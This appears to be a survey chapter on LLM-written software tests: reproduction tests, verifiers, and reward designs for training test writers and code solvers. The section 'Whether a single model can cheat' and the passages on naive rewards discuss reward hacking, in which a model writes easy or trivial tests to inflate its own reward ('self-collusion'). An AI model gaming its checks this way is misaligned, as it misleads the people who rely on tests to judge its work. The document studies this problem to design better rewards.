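Requiring the Fixer to pass the Auditor's tests lowered the result because many of those tests were wrong. Of the 1,039 tests that the researchers could check on APPS, 75.6% had the right expected output and only 12.9% exposed a fault, so wrong tests outnumbered those that exposed a fault by almost two to one. On CodeContests, where more of the programs were faulty, 70.8% of 541 tests were right and 32.0% exposed a fault.

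### Reproduction tests for whole projects

In a large software project, a repair task usually starts with a bug report. A *reproduction test* turns the report into a runnable check that should fail on the current code and pass once the bug is fixed.

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,983 such tasks built from the bugs in SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes. Its projects average about 1,560 files and 337,000 lines of code. A set of generated tests succeeds if the reference fix makes at least one of them change from failing to passing and none fails afterwards.

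Agents designed to repair code did better at reproducing bugs than a method designed for that purpose. Methods that were good at fixing bugs also tended to be good at reproducing them, but a method's success in fixing a particular bug did not predict whether it could reproduce that bug. A perfect combination of the four best methods would have reproduced 71% more bugs than the best one alone.

Reproduction tests can filter *patches*, which are proposed changes to the code. A system first discards generated tests that pass on the original code, since these cannot reproduce the bug. It then runs the remaining tests on each patch and keeps the patches that pass. Mündler and colleagues found that this more than doubled the precision of SWE-agent, an early coding agent.

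The filter can check only half of the definition, that a test fails on the original code. The test may fail because it contains a typing error or expects the wrong behavior. Without a reference fix, nobody knows whether the test would pass on correct code.

### Combining tests with a model that reads the attempt

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to choose among patches from a 32-billion-parameter model. A single attempt fixed 34.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while at least one of 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of them.

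The first verifier runs ten tests that a trained testing agent writes for the bug after exploring the project. It also runs the project's existing tests and gives zero to any patch that does worse on them than the best patch. Each remaining patch earns a point for every generated test it passes. The second verifier is a model with 14 billion parameters that runs no code. It reads the record of an attempt, including the agent's reasoning and its patch, and estimates the probability that the patch is correct.

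Neither verifier alone got beyond about 42–43%, however many attempts it could choose from. The generated tests often gave correct and wrong patches the same score. The model that read the attempts was better at separating them, but the agent's commentary and style could sway it. Since the two verifiers had different weaknesses, combining them raised the result to 49.4% with 16 attempts and 51.0% with 26. The result with 26 attempts achieved a little over half of the gain possible from choosing perfectly among them.

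### Reproduction tests that accept the wrong fix

A test can meet the full definition of a reproduction test and still be of no use for repair. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy left out the brackets around some denominators, which changed the meaning of the printed formula. The right fix corrects the rule for adding brackets. A wrong fix simplifies the formula before printing, so the problem disappears in the reported case and the faulty rule remains. Three tests treat these fixes differently:

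- A *rigorous* test checks the exact printed formula, so the right fix passes and the wrong one fails.
- A *lax* test checks only that the output differs from the known wrong formula, so both fixes pass.
- A *misaligned* test expects the simplified formula, so the right fix fails and the wrong one passes. Such a test is toxic.

To classify tests, the researchers had a model write plausible but wrong variations of the reference fix. A test's *laxity rate* is the share of these variations that pass it but fail the ground-truth test. The researchers called a reproduction test lax if its rate was at least the median, 20.2%, and rigorous otherwise, so the two groups are equal in size by design. Misaligned tests are those that do not meet the definition of a reproduction test. They made up 30% of the 1,578 tests, which came from four test-writing methods.

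The researchers then gave each test to an agent running GPT-5-mini and compared its success on the same bug with and without the test.

| Kind of test | Number of tests | Bugs fixed without the test | Bugs fixed with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

Only the rigorous tests improved the agent's results. The misaligned tests made the results slightly worse, and they came from harder bugs, where even a good test writer has more trouble.

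Errors in the fix and the test are more closely linked when one agent writes both. In that experiment, both were wrong for 19.9% of 433 bugs, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. For another 80 bugs, the agent wrote a valid reproduction test but stopped at a wrong fix because the fix passed that test.

The paper's remedy, CoHarden, requires the agent to write a reproduction test before it changes any code, so that the test cannot copy the fix. After the agent has written a fix, a model creates up to 12 altered versions of it with typical mistakes, such as hiding the symptom or handling only the reported input. CoHarden runs the new test and the previous round's test on these versions. If too many pass the new test but fail the previous one, the test has become too lenient, and the agent must tighten it and revise the fix.

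With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden fixed 69.4% of the 433 bugs, compared with 61.4% when the same agent wrote a fix and a test together. It fixed 62.4% without the test-first step and 61.0% without the tightening, so neither part helped much alone. With Claude Opus 4.5, CoHarden fixed 78.7%, compared with 70.8% for the agent that wrote both together. Most of the gain came in the first rounds, possibly because the test and the fix keep adapting to each other, and neither can expose a mistake they share.

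### Tests that agents write while they work

Coding agents often write tests without being told to. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined the records of six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each model used a simple program that let it run commands and advised it to test unusual cases. The researchers then reran four of the models on these tasks with an instruction either to write at least one new test file or to write none.

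| Model | Tasks with new test files | Tasks solved | New instruction | Tasks solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 372 | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 371 | Write tests | 366 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 359 | Write tests | 359 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 317 | Write no tests | 304 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 305 | | |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 300 | Write no tests | 291 |

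Writing tests more often was not associated with solving more tasks. When instructed to write tests, GPT-5.2 did so on nearly every task and solved the same number as without the instruction, although 27 tasks changed from unsolved to solved and another 27 from solved to unsolved. It also produced about 20% more output. When told not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking read 49% less text per task and DeepSeek read 33% less.

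None of the four changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant, but the data do not rule out a modest effect. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out code directly.

Many of the new files were hardly tests in the usual sense, because they printed values for the agent to judge and could not reject a wrong patch automatically. Across the five models that wrote them regularly, the files contained 44,196 statements that printed a value and 8,796 that checked a condition. The agents mostly ran the code to see what it did, much as in repair from a trace.

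Tests that agents add to real projects have other weaknesses. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files from agents with 24,941 from people. In a random sample of the agents' files, 27.7% used zero as an input, compared with 11.2% of the people's files. The agents also tried missing values and empty lists more often. Neither group's files used −1, the only negative input the researchers looked for.

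The researchers also compared how strict the checks were, but they consider that result invalid because their tool could not properly read the plain `assert` statements common in Python tests. They also searched for code that often makes a test *flaky*, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same program, such as code that uses random numbers or reads or writes files. The agents' files contained 0.41 such patterns on average, compared with 0.30 in the people's files. These patterns show only a risk, since a test can use random numbers and still be reliable. When a test is flaky, running it several times before each repair can keep the solver from changing a correct program because of a chance failure.

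## Training a model to write tests

Using generated tests to repair code brought little improvement until Tang and colleagues trained a model for the task. Most such training uses reinforcement learning, which scores each test the model writes. The results depend on the scoring rule, and the obvious rules fail.

### Why simple rewards fail

In the odd-numbers task, one wrong program counts positions from 1, another ignores positions, and a third ignores oddness. The table shows how five tests for this task score under three rules. One rule rewards soundness, one gives a point for each wrong program that fails the test, and one gives those points only if the test is sound.

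| Input and expected output | Sound? | Wrong programs that fail | Reward for soundness | Reward for failures | Reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0], 0 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| [2, 4], 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [3, 5, 2, 7], 3 | Yes | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| [4, 3, 6, 9], 12 | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| [4, 3, 6, 9], 7 | No | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Under the soundness rule, the trivial first test gets the same reward as the third, which catches every wrong program. Trivial tests are easier to get right, so training favors them. Under the failure rule, the nonsensical last test gets the same reward as the best one, because no program returns 7.

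*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward that was a weighted average of two scores, one for valid tests and one for tests that are hard to pass. The model settled on trivial tests when all the weight was on validity, and training became unstable when all the weight was on difficulty. The share of correct tests multiplied by the mutation score was 3.9% with all the weight on difficulty and 7.1% with equal weights.

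The last rule in the table ranks the tests properly, but a weak model almost never earns the reward. This matters because of how the training works. Most of the methods in this section use *GRPO*, short for group relative policy optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward r gets the score

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

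Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If every attempt in a group earns 0, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the task. For example, if each test has a 1% chance of earning the reward, all the tests in a group of 16 earn 0 about 85% of the time. When Xu and colleagues rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model only for sound tests that broke a given program, its rewards stayed near zero for long periods.

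### Learning from examples

In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate a fixed collection of good answers, so the training needs no reward. UTGEN, a 2025 method, uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to write tests that reveal flaws in faulty code. According to Wang and colleagues, its training data come from reference solutions and deliberately altered versions of them.

The UTGEN paper identified a trade-off between breaking faulty code and stating the right output. Inputs that expose a fault are often unusual cases, for which the right output is harder to work out. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured both abilities on 911 pairs of a task and a faulty program. The last column of the table counts only tests that expose the fault and also have the right output. The paper's own method, ATGen, uses reinforcement learning.

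| Test writer | Right expected output | Faulty program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| UTGEN, 7 billion parameters | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| ATGen, 7 billion parameters | 74.4% | 37.0% |

The same team showed that changing the reward can trade right outputs for fault-exposing inputs, or the reverse, without making a model's tests more useful. When they rewarded right outputs and fault-exposing inputs separately, 62.6% of the inputs exposed the fault, but only 44.7% of the outputs were right. When they rewarded only tests that had both, the figures were 47.5% and 67.7%. Either way, about 30% of the tests had a right output and caught the faulty program.

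Sol-Ver, another 2025 method, trains one model to write both programs and tests. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, describe it as supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Sol-Ver selects its tests by branch coverage. In their comparison, a Sol-Ver model built on Llama 3.1 8B solved 41.0% of MBPP and 27.2% of LiveCodeBench, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training solved 66.3% and 26.9%. These figures probably depend more on the starting model than on the training.

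A fixed collection also contains a fixed set of mistakes. As the solver improves, it stops making those mistakes and starts making others that the test writer wasn't trained on.

### A reward built on the average lead

CURE, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains one model as both solver and test writer while the solver's mistakes change. Its reward for a test comes from the correct program's average lead per test,

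μ = q(1 − a) − (1 − q)b,

where q is the share of sound tests, and a and b are the chances that a wrong program passes a sound and an unsound test. The larger μ is, the fewer tests pass-count selection needs.

Each training step works as follows for every task in the batch:

1. The model writes 16 programs and, separately, 16 tests. It sees only the task description in both cases.
2. The computer runs every program on the generated tests and on the task's ground-truth tests.
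3. A program counts as correct if it passes all the ground-truth tests. Its own reward is the number of them that it passes.
4. Each generated test earns a reward that depends on which programs pass it.
5. GRPO updates the model on the programs, then on the tests.

To obtain the reward for a single test, the researchers estimate q, a and b from the pass matrix. They set q to 1 if every correct program passes the test and to 0 otherwise. The share of wrong programs that pass the test gives a or b. Suppose that there are W wrong programs and f of them fail the test. The estimate of μ is then f / W for a test that seems sound and −(W − f) / W for one that does not. W is the same for every test of a task, so the method drops it:

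- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

The table applies this rule to the five tests of the odd-numbers task.

| Test | Correct program | Counts positions from 1 | Ignores positions | Ignores oddness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
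| [0], expected 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| [2, 4], expected 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [3, 5, 2, 7], expected 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| [4, 3, 6, 9], expected 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| [4, 3, 6, 9], expected 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The toxic test in the fourth row gets the lowest reward because two wrong programs gain a point from it. The trivial test and the nonsensical one both get 0, which makes sense for pass-count selection because neither changes the ranking.

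The rule depends on having both correct and wrong programs among the 16. If all are wrong, there is no correct program to check a test's soundness against, and if all are correct, there is no wrong program for a test to catch. The rule also depends on good ground-truth tests. If these miss a mistake, a wrong program counts as correct, and a generated test that exposes the mistake looks unsound.

CURE therefore needs no reference solution, but it still needs trusted tests. *LLM-Based Test Generation* also notes that a method that doesn't use trusted code may still need trusted supervision.

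### What CURE gained

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 350 steps on 4,500 of the easier CodeContests tasks. Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points. The share of tasks solved in one attempt rose by 5.3 points, and the share solved by using 16 generated tests to choose among 16 programs rose by 9.0 points. The table shows results for two of the benchmarks.

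| Model and benchmark | Correct tests, before and after | One attempt, before and after | Best of 16, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, LiveBench | 26.5%, 54.8% | 31.1%, 37.1% | 35.9%, 51.6% |
| 14 billion parameters, LiveBench | 27.8%, 73.3% | 36.4%, 47.5% | 51.7%, 60.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, Codeforces | 18.9%, 45.6% | 5.4%, 8.2% | 8.9%, 16.1% |
| 14 billion parameters, Codeforces | 20.7%, 82.3% | 7.3%, 12.1% | 12.5%, 25.9% |

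A test counts as correct here if it agrees with a trusted program. On three of the five benchmarks, a stronger model, QwQ-32B, wrote that program, and the researchers accepted it if it passed all the ground-truth tests. The best-of-16 figures come from a single run per benchmark, so they are less certain than the others.

The researchers also tried a simpler reward on the 14-billion-parameter model, which gave a test 1 if every correct program passed it and 0 otherwise. With this reward, a was 42.2% and b was 14.7%, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% with the reward built on μ. If 70% of the tests were sound in both cases, μ would be 0.36 with the simpler reward and 0.42 with the other. The model trained with the reward built on μ would then need about a quarter fewer tests for the same assurance.

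In the same comparisons, training only the solver did not make the model's tests more accurate. Imitating the positively rewarded answers did worse than reinforcement learning, probably because imitation doesn't use the bad examples.

Reasoning models can use many tokens to write a test. Qwen3-4B averaged 4,711 tokens per test on LiveBench, so the researchers changed the reward to favor shorter answers. A good test's new reward is the median length of the good answers minus its own length, so a good test whose answer is longer than the median gets a negative reward. Every bad test gets the same reward as the longest good one. After 50 training steps, the average length on LiveBench fell to 3,067 tokens and the share of correct tests rose from 36.8% to 84.6%. The share of tasks the model solved in one attempt rose by only about two percentage points, so the training mainly improved its tests.

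The trained test writer also helped other solvers. GPT-4o-mini solved 12.0% of the Codeforces tasks in one attempt and 13.5% when it chose among 16 programs with its own tests. With tests from the trained 4-billion-parameter model, it solved 21.2%, at about half the cost. Across the five benchmarks, the trained model's tests improved on the solver's own tests by an average of 5.5 points for GPT-4o-mini, but only 1.8 points for the stronger GPT-4.1-mini.

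### Soundness first, then counterexamples

Xu and colleagues' Test Cases Scaling deals with the scarcity of rewards by splitting training into two stages. One model again plays both roles, but here the test writer sees the candidate program it has to test. The solver earns a reward only for passing all of the dataset's own tests, so the generated tests don't affect its reward.

The first stage trains the model to write sound tests. A test earns a reward of 1 if the reference solution returns the expected output and the test is not a copy of an example in the task description, and 0 otherwise. The test writer sees programs from the solver's recent attempts, which need only run without crashing.

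The second stage begins when about 75% of the tests are sound. The system replaces the programs in its store with ones that run but fail at least one of the dataset's tests. A test now earns 1 only if it is sound and the program shown to the test writer fails it, whether or not other programs do. A crash or a timeout counts as a failure. The store keeps only recent attempts, so the test writer always practices on the solver's current mistakes.

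One task gives a football match's score at several moments and asks how many times the match could have been level. The solver's program handled the stretches between known scores one at a time and counted a level score twice if one stretch ended on it and the next began there. The test writer produced a match with known scores of 0–0, 2–2 and 3–3. The right answer is 4, for 0–0, 1–1, 2–2 and 3–3, but the program counted 2–2 twice and returned 5.

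The training data came from TACO. The researchers kept 6,318 of its 25,433 problems, each with at least 50 tests and a Python solution that passed them all. They compared the method with supervised training in the style of Sol-Ver, which used examples written by a 32-billion-parameter model. Its test examples were also sound and exposed a wrong program, but this set of examples did not change during training. The table shows the share of tasks that the 7-billion-parameter model solved.

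| Training | TACO, one attempt | TACO, own tests | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, own tests | LiveCodeBench, public and own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 18.7% | 28.6% | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| Supervised | 18.9% | 27.3% | 32.1% | 44.7% | 47.8% |
| Test Cases Scaling | 24.1% | 35.4% | 37.0% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

Even before training, the model's own tests raised its result on LiveCodeBench from 28.6% to 43.0%. Using only the human-written public tests, about 2.6 per problem, gave 46.0%. Adding the untrained model's tests to the public tests gained only 0.2 percentage points.

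After training, selecting solutions with the model's own tests gave 48.8%, partly because the model had become a better solver. Selection added 14 points on LiveCodeBench before training and 12 points afterwards. On TACO it added 4 points before and 11 points after, which is better evidence that the tests improved.

To separate the two effects, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on programs only, on tests only, and on both. The table gives the results on TACO.

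| Training on | One attempt | Choosing by own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Programs only | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Tests only | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| Both | 12.3% | 20.5% |

A model trained only to write programs solved twice as many tasks, but its tests were almost useless for choosing among programs. The model trained only to write tests also became slightly better at solving tasks, perhaps because working out an expected output takes some of the same reasoning.

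The second stage proved necessary because sound tests that don't target the solver's mistakes add little to a few public examples. The researchers trained another version of the 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, using the soundness reward throughout. When this version chose among 16 programs on TACO, adding its own tests to the public ones improved the score by 0.9 points, compared with 3.1 points for the two-stage version.

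The model writes only one test per answer. Xu and colleagues avoided longer suites because they expected the model to exploit any simple reward for them. It could write many easy tests if the reward counted correct ones, or a single safe test if the reward measured the share that were correct.

### Seven designs compared

UTRL, ATGen and Code-A1 train a solver and a test writer against each other, though in different ways. CVeDRL (Shi and colleagues) rewards branch coverage. CoVer (Nunez and Najafirad) rewards tests for the information they give about a program's quality.

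| Method | What earns a test its reward | Reference solution in training | Test writer sees a program | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | All correct programs pass, wrong ones fail | No, only ground-truth tests | No | One, in both roles |
| Test Cases Scaling | Right output; later, the program shown must also fail | Yes | Yes | One, in both roles |
| UTRL | It catches the solver's wrong programs | Yes | No | Two, both in training |
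| ATGen | Right output, required format, the faulty program fails | Yes | Yes, a faulty one | Two, only the test writer in training |
| Code-A1 | Valid tests that are harder than earlier ones | Yes | Yes | Two, both in training |
| CVeDRL | Required format, right output, high branch coverage | Yes, the program shown | Yes, a correct one | One, for tests only |
| CoVer | Better programs pass more often than worse ones | No, only ground-truth tests | No | One, in both roles |

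All seven methods use trusted information during training, but none needs it to write tests for a new task. Some methods show the test writer a program, and for a new task that program may be wrong.

### Opponents that adapt

In UTRL, the test writer learns to catch the solver's errors while the solver learns to pass the tests. Bruches and colleagues report that a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote better tests after this training than after supervised fine-tuning, and also did better than GPT-4.1.

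ATGen trains only the test writer but makes its opponent harder over time. When the test writer catches the faulty program for a task, the system looks for a new one:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes solutions from the task description alone.
2. The system looks for a solution that fails the ground-truth tests but passes the test writer's latest test.
3. If it finds one, that program replaces the old one in the training data.

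Telling GPT-4o-mini to write a program with a hidden bug would have been cheaper, but Li and colleagues avoided this because planted bugs may differ from the mistakes that models make naturally.

The search found a suitable program 17.1% of the time with up to ten tries per task, and 23.7% of the time with 30. More tries also led to the same trade-off as before, in which the test writer's inputs exposed a fault slightly more often (49.9% instead of 48.0%) but its expected outputs were right less often (70.7% instead of 74.1%).

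ATGen keeps most of its advantage over UTGEN without the changing opponent. A 7-billion-parameter version trained on a fixed set of faulty programs caught 34.0% of the test programs, compared with 16.2% for UTGEN. Training against the changing opponent raised ATGen's rate to 37.0%.

Code-A1 trains two models, a program writer and a test writer. For each task, the program writer writes eight programs, and the test writer reads each program and writes eight suites of five tests for it. Code-A1 uses a reference solution to check the tests and correct any wrong expected outputs, so the program writer never loses reward because of them, though the test writer still does.

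The system also keeps a *Mistake Book* for each task, a list of tests that earlier programs failed. It removes a test once the solver has learned to pass it. The test writer's difficulty score compares new tests with this list:

difficulty = (share of old tests passed − share of new tests passed + 1) / 2.

If a program passes 80% of the old tests and 60% of the new ones, the difficulty score is 0.6. If 80% of the new tests are valid, the final reward is 0.7, because it weights validity and difficulty equally.

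In one task, the solver had to write a program that returns all distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. Its program returned the same set more than once when the list had many repeated numbers, but it passed all the human-written tests. Before training, the test writer's closest test was a list of four zeros, which is too short to trigger the fault. After training, it wrote the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with target 0, for which the program returns −2, 1, 1 twice.

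The 1.5-billion-parameter models were also trained with one feature removed at a time. The solver's result on HumanEval+ fell from 72.7% to 68.7% when the test writer could not see the program, and to 69.7% without the Mistake Book. In another version, the test writer supplied only inputs, and the reference solution supplied the outputs. The solver did almost as well on average over three benchmarks (56.6% instead of 57.0%), but only 11.2% of the test writer's complete tests were correct, compared with 27.1% for the full method and 16.3% before any training. A test writer that will later work without a reference solution needs practice at predicting outputs.

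### Whether a single model can cheat

Wang, Yan and colleagues use two models because they expect a single model to take advantage of having both roles. A model rewarded both for passing tests and for writing tests that catch mistakes in its own programs can write easy tests, losing some reward as the test writer but regaining it as the solver. They call this *self-collusion* and argue that it is easier when the test writer can see the program. Hiding the program reduces the risk, but the test writer then produces generic tests that miss the particular mistakes in the code.

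The experiments measure how much hiding the program hurts performance, because the single model in the comparison doesn't see it. They don't show whether a single model that saw the program would cheat. The table compares the two designs by the average share of tasks solved on three benchmarks and by the product of test correctness and mutation score.

| Model size | Tasks solved, one model | Tasks solved, two models | Test score, one model | Test score, two models |
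|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 55.9% | 57.0% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| 3 billion parameters | 64.7% | 66.2% | 15.1% | 15.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | 70.4% | 70.7% | 19.5% | 19.7% |

The two-model design did better every time, but only slightly, and the difference in tasks solved was smallest for the largest model. Two models also take more memory and computation than one.

Self-collusion is possible only if the solver's reward depends on the generated tests. In CURE, Test Cases Scaling and CoVer, the solver's reward comes from trusted tests, so easy generated tests don't increase it. The test writer in Test Cases Scaling sees the program, yet its tests still became more useful during training. The danger that Wang, Yan and colleagues describe therefore applies mainly to systems that try to do without trusted tests.

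### Rewarding coverage

CVeDRL aims for a test writer small enough to be fast. Shi and colleagues trained a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to read a program and write a test suite for it. During training, they gave it only programs they assumed were correct.

A suite loses 1 point if it is not in the required form and gains 1 if it is. A well-formed suite then loses 2 more points if it crashes, or between 1 and 2 if an expected output is wrong. If every test passes, it gains a reward for branch coverage. In the first version, this reward was simply the share c of branches that the tests reached. The model then wrote tests for ordinary cases and ignored unusual ones, because reaching the last few branches gained it so little. The researchers changed the reward to

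(e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1),

where α is a positive number that sets how steeply the reward rises near full coverage. With α = 3, for example, going from 90% to 100% coverage adds 0.27 to the reward instead of 0.10.

They also adjusted the reward for difficulty. Before running any tests, they used a formula to estimate, from 0 to 1, how hard each program is to read and maintain. On hard programs, the reward for a passing suite is up to twice as large and the penalty for wrong outputs is smaller. On MBPP+, 69.5% of the suites passed with the basic reward. The difficulty adjustment raised this to 80.0%, the new coverage reward to 71.4%, and the two together to 83.7%.

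CVeDRL's tests were about as useful as those of CodeRM, a test-writing model trained with supervised learning and more than ten times its size. When Llama3-8B used either model's tests to choose among its programs, it solved 72.1% of the HumanEval+ tasks. CVeDRL produced its tests in a little over a third of the time CodeRM took.

However, the reward does not teach the model to disagree with a faulty program. Every program in training was correct, so a test writer could always state the right output by working out what the program returns. Selection can still work if the candidates make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their model struggles to tell correct programs from wrong ones, and they suggest adding mutants to the training.

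### Rewarding information

CURE sorts programs into correct and wrong, which wastes information when every program is wrong but some are nearly right. In CoVer, each program instead gets a grade y, the share of ground-truth tests that it passes. Nunez and Najafirad then reward a test for how much its results reveal about the grades. The measure is *mutual information*,

I = Σ P(e, v) log₂ [P(e, v) / (P(e) P(v))],

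where e is the test's result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), v is a grade, and each P is a share of the programs. The sum runs over all combinations of result and grade. Mutual information is 0 if knowing whether a program passed says nothing about its grade. With results of only two kinds, it can't exceed 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Suppose that four programs pass 6, 6, 2 and 2 of seven ground-truth tests.

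| Test | Results for the four programs | Mutual information | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates good programs from poor ones | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Catches one poor program | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Trivial | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated to quality | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backwards | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last test also carries a full bit of information, because its result determines the grade, but it passes the poor programs and fails the good ones. CoVer therefore rewards a test only if its results have a positive covariance with the grades, meaning that better programs tend to pass. If programs were graded only as right or wrong, all four would be wrong, so their grades would be identical and every test would get a reward of 0.

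The second part of the method removes redundant tests. The model writes 32 tests per task, and CoVer keeps 16. It drops invalid tests first, then tests with the same input as another, then tests with the same pass/fail results as another. Without this step, the model would be rewarded many times for a test it writes often, and would write even more like it.

CoVer's training raised the average share of tasks solved on five benchmarks from 30.2% to 35.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 35.8% to 42.9% for the 14-billion-parameter version. CURE's models of the same sizes reached 34.5% and 42.1%. Two training runs of CoVer differed by 0.6 points at the smaller size and 0.35 at the larger, so its lead over CURE is larger than the variation between runs, though not by much.

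The researchers repeated the smaller model's training with one part changed at a time:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 35.9% |
| All-or-nothing grades | 34.8% |
| No removal of repeated tests | 34.3% |
| Reward 1 if all correct programs pass, 0 otherwise | 33.9% |
| No test writing | 33.5% |

Training the solver to write tests with the simple soundness reward made it only 0.4 points better than training it on programs alone. With the information reward, the gain was 2.4 points. When the trained model was both the solver and the test writer in CodeT, it solved 42.5% of the tasks with eight candidates, compared with 39.0% for the untrained model.

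CoVer never checks directly whether a test is sound, so it can give a toxic test a high reward. Suppose that five programs pass 7, 6, 6, 2 and 2 of the seven ground-truth tests, and that a generated test makes the same mistake as the two programs that pass six. Those two pass the generated test, and the other three, including the correct one, fail it. A program's grade fully determines whether it passes, so the mutual information is 0.97 bits, the maximum for a test that two of five programs pass. The covariance is also positive, because the programs that pass have an above-average grade. CoVer would therefore reward this test highly, while CURE would give it −2. Such cases are most likely when nearly correct programs share a mistake, which is also when a sound test matters most for pass-count selection.

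## Generated tests as the reward for training a solver

Competition websites keep their tests for most problems private, as He and colleagues found when they built HardTests, a large dataset of programming tasks. Anyone training a solver on these problems needs other tests, which a model can write. The training follows what Chambon and colleagues call an established recipe. The solver writes several programs for a task, each program that passes a set of hidden tests earns a reward, and GRPO makes the programs with above-average rewards more likely.

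### One missing test

Suppose the training task is the cinema function, which charges 5 for anyone under 18 and 10 for everyone else. The solver writes eight programs. Two are correct, two charge an 18-year-old the child's price because they use `<=` instead of `<`, and four have more obvious mistakes. The table gives each program's GRPO score under three test suites, all of which include tests for ages 10 and 30.

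| Program | No test for age 18 | Age 18 pays 10 (right) | Age 18 pays 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (2 programs) | 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Mistake at age 18 (2 programs) | 1 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Other mistakes (4 programs) | −1 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Without a test for age 18, training rewards programs with the mistake as much as correct ones. If training continued until every program passed, the reward would be perfect, but only about half of the solver's programs would be correct. The other half would contain the mistake, up from a quarter at the start. If the test for age 18 expected the wrong answer, the solver would learn the mistake and unlearn the correct rule.

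Someone who used the tests for ages 10 and 30 to choose one of the eight programs would also pick a wrong one half of the time, but that would affect only one answer. In training, the solver attempts the task many times and earns the same reward for the same mistake. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, contrasts this with random errors in the verdicts, which tend to average out because they reward a mistake on one attempt and punish it on the next. A missing test favors the same wrong programs every time.

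### Training without trusted tests

Wang and colleagues, who developed CURE, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps, rewarding it for passing tests from their 4-billion-parameter test writer instead of ground-truth tests. Training the same model for 150 steps with ground-truth tests produced similar gains on all three measures: tasks solved in one attempt, accuracy of the model's own tests, and tasks solved by choosing among 16 programs.

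So generated tests can replace trusted ones as the reward, at least for a solver of this size over a short run. But the method still depends on trusted tests indirectly, because the test writer learned its skill from them. The test writer was also a better programmer than the solver. It is a reasoning model that solved 74.6% of LiveBench tasks in one attempt, compared with 36.4% for the 14-billion-parameter solver before training. A company that trains a leading solver has no stronger model to write its tests. A run of 150 steps may also be too short for a solver to drift toward mistakes that the tests miss. Wang and colleagues list training without any trusted data as future work.

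Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a 3-billion-parameter solver. Tests from their trained test writer, ATGen, produced a better solver than tests from UTGEN or from an untrained model of the same size. They compared only generated tests, so the results don't show how close ATGen's tests came to matching trusted ones.

### Tests that get harder

Tests that every program passes teach the solver nothing. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, describe a way to make tests harder before training starts. Their first step comes from AceCoder, a 2025 method in which a model rewrites an existing problem as a new one and writes tests for it in a single pass. In EvolveCoder, GPT-4.1 mini makes the problem harder and writes about 20 tests. Eight open models then write eight programs each, and the tests go through three rounds of revision:

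1. The computer runs all 64 programs on all the tests.
2. The test writer sees the two programs that pass the most tests and three whose results differ most from one another. It writes new tests for cases that the old ones missed.
3. The test writer sees five programs with nearly identical results and writes tests that some of them pass and others fail.
4. A filter drops tests that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, because these are probably wrong, and most of the tests that duplicate another test's results.

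Over the three rounds, the programs' pass@1 on these tests fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. The researchers then used each round's tests to train Qwen3-4B, which had also written eight of the 64 programs. The table shows its average over five scores from four benchmarks.

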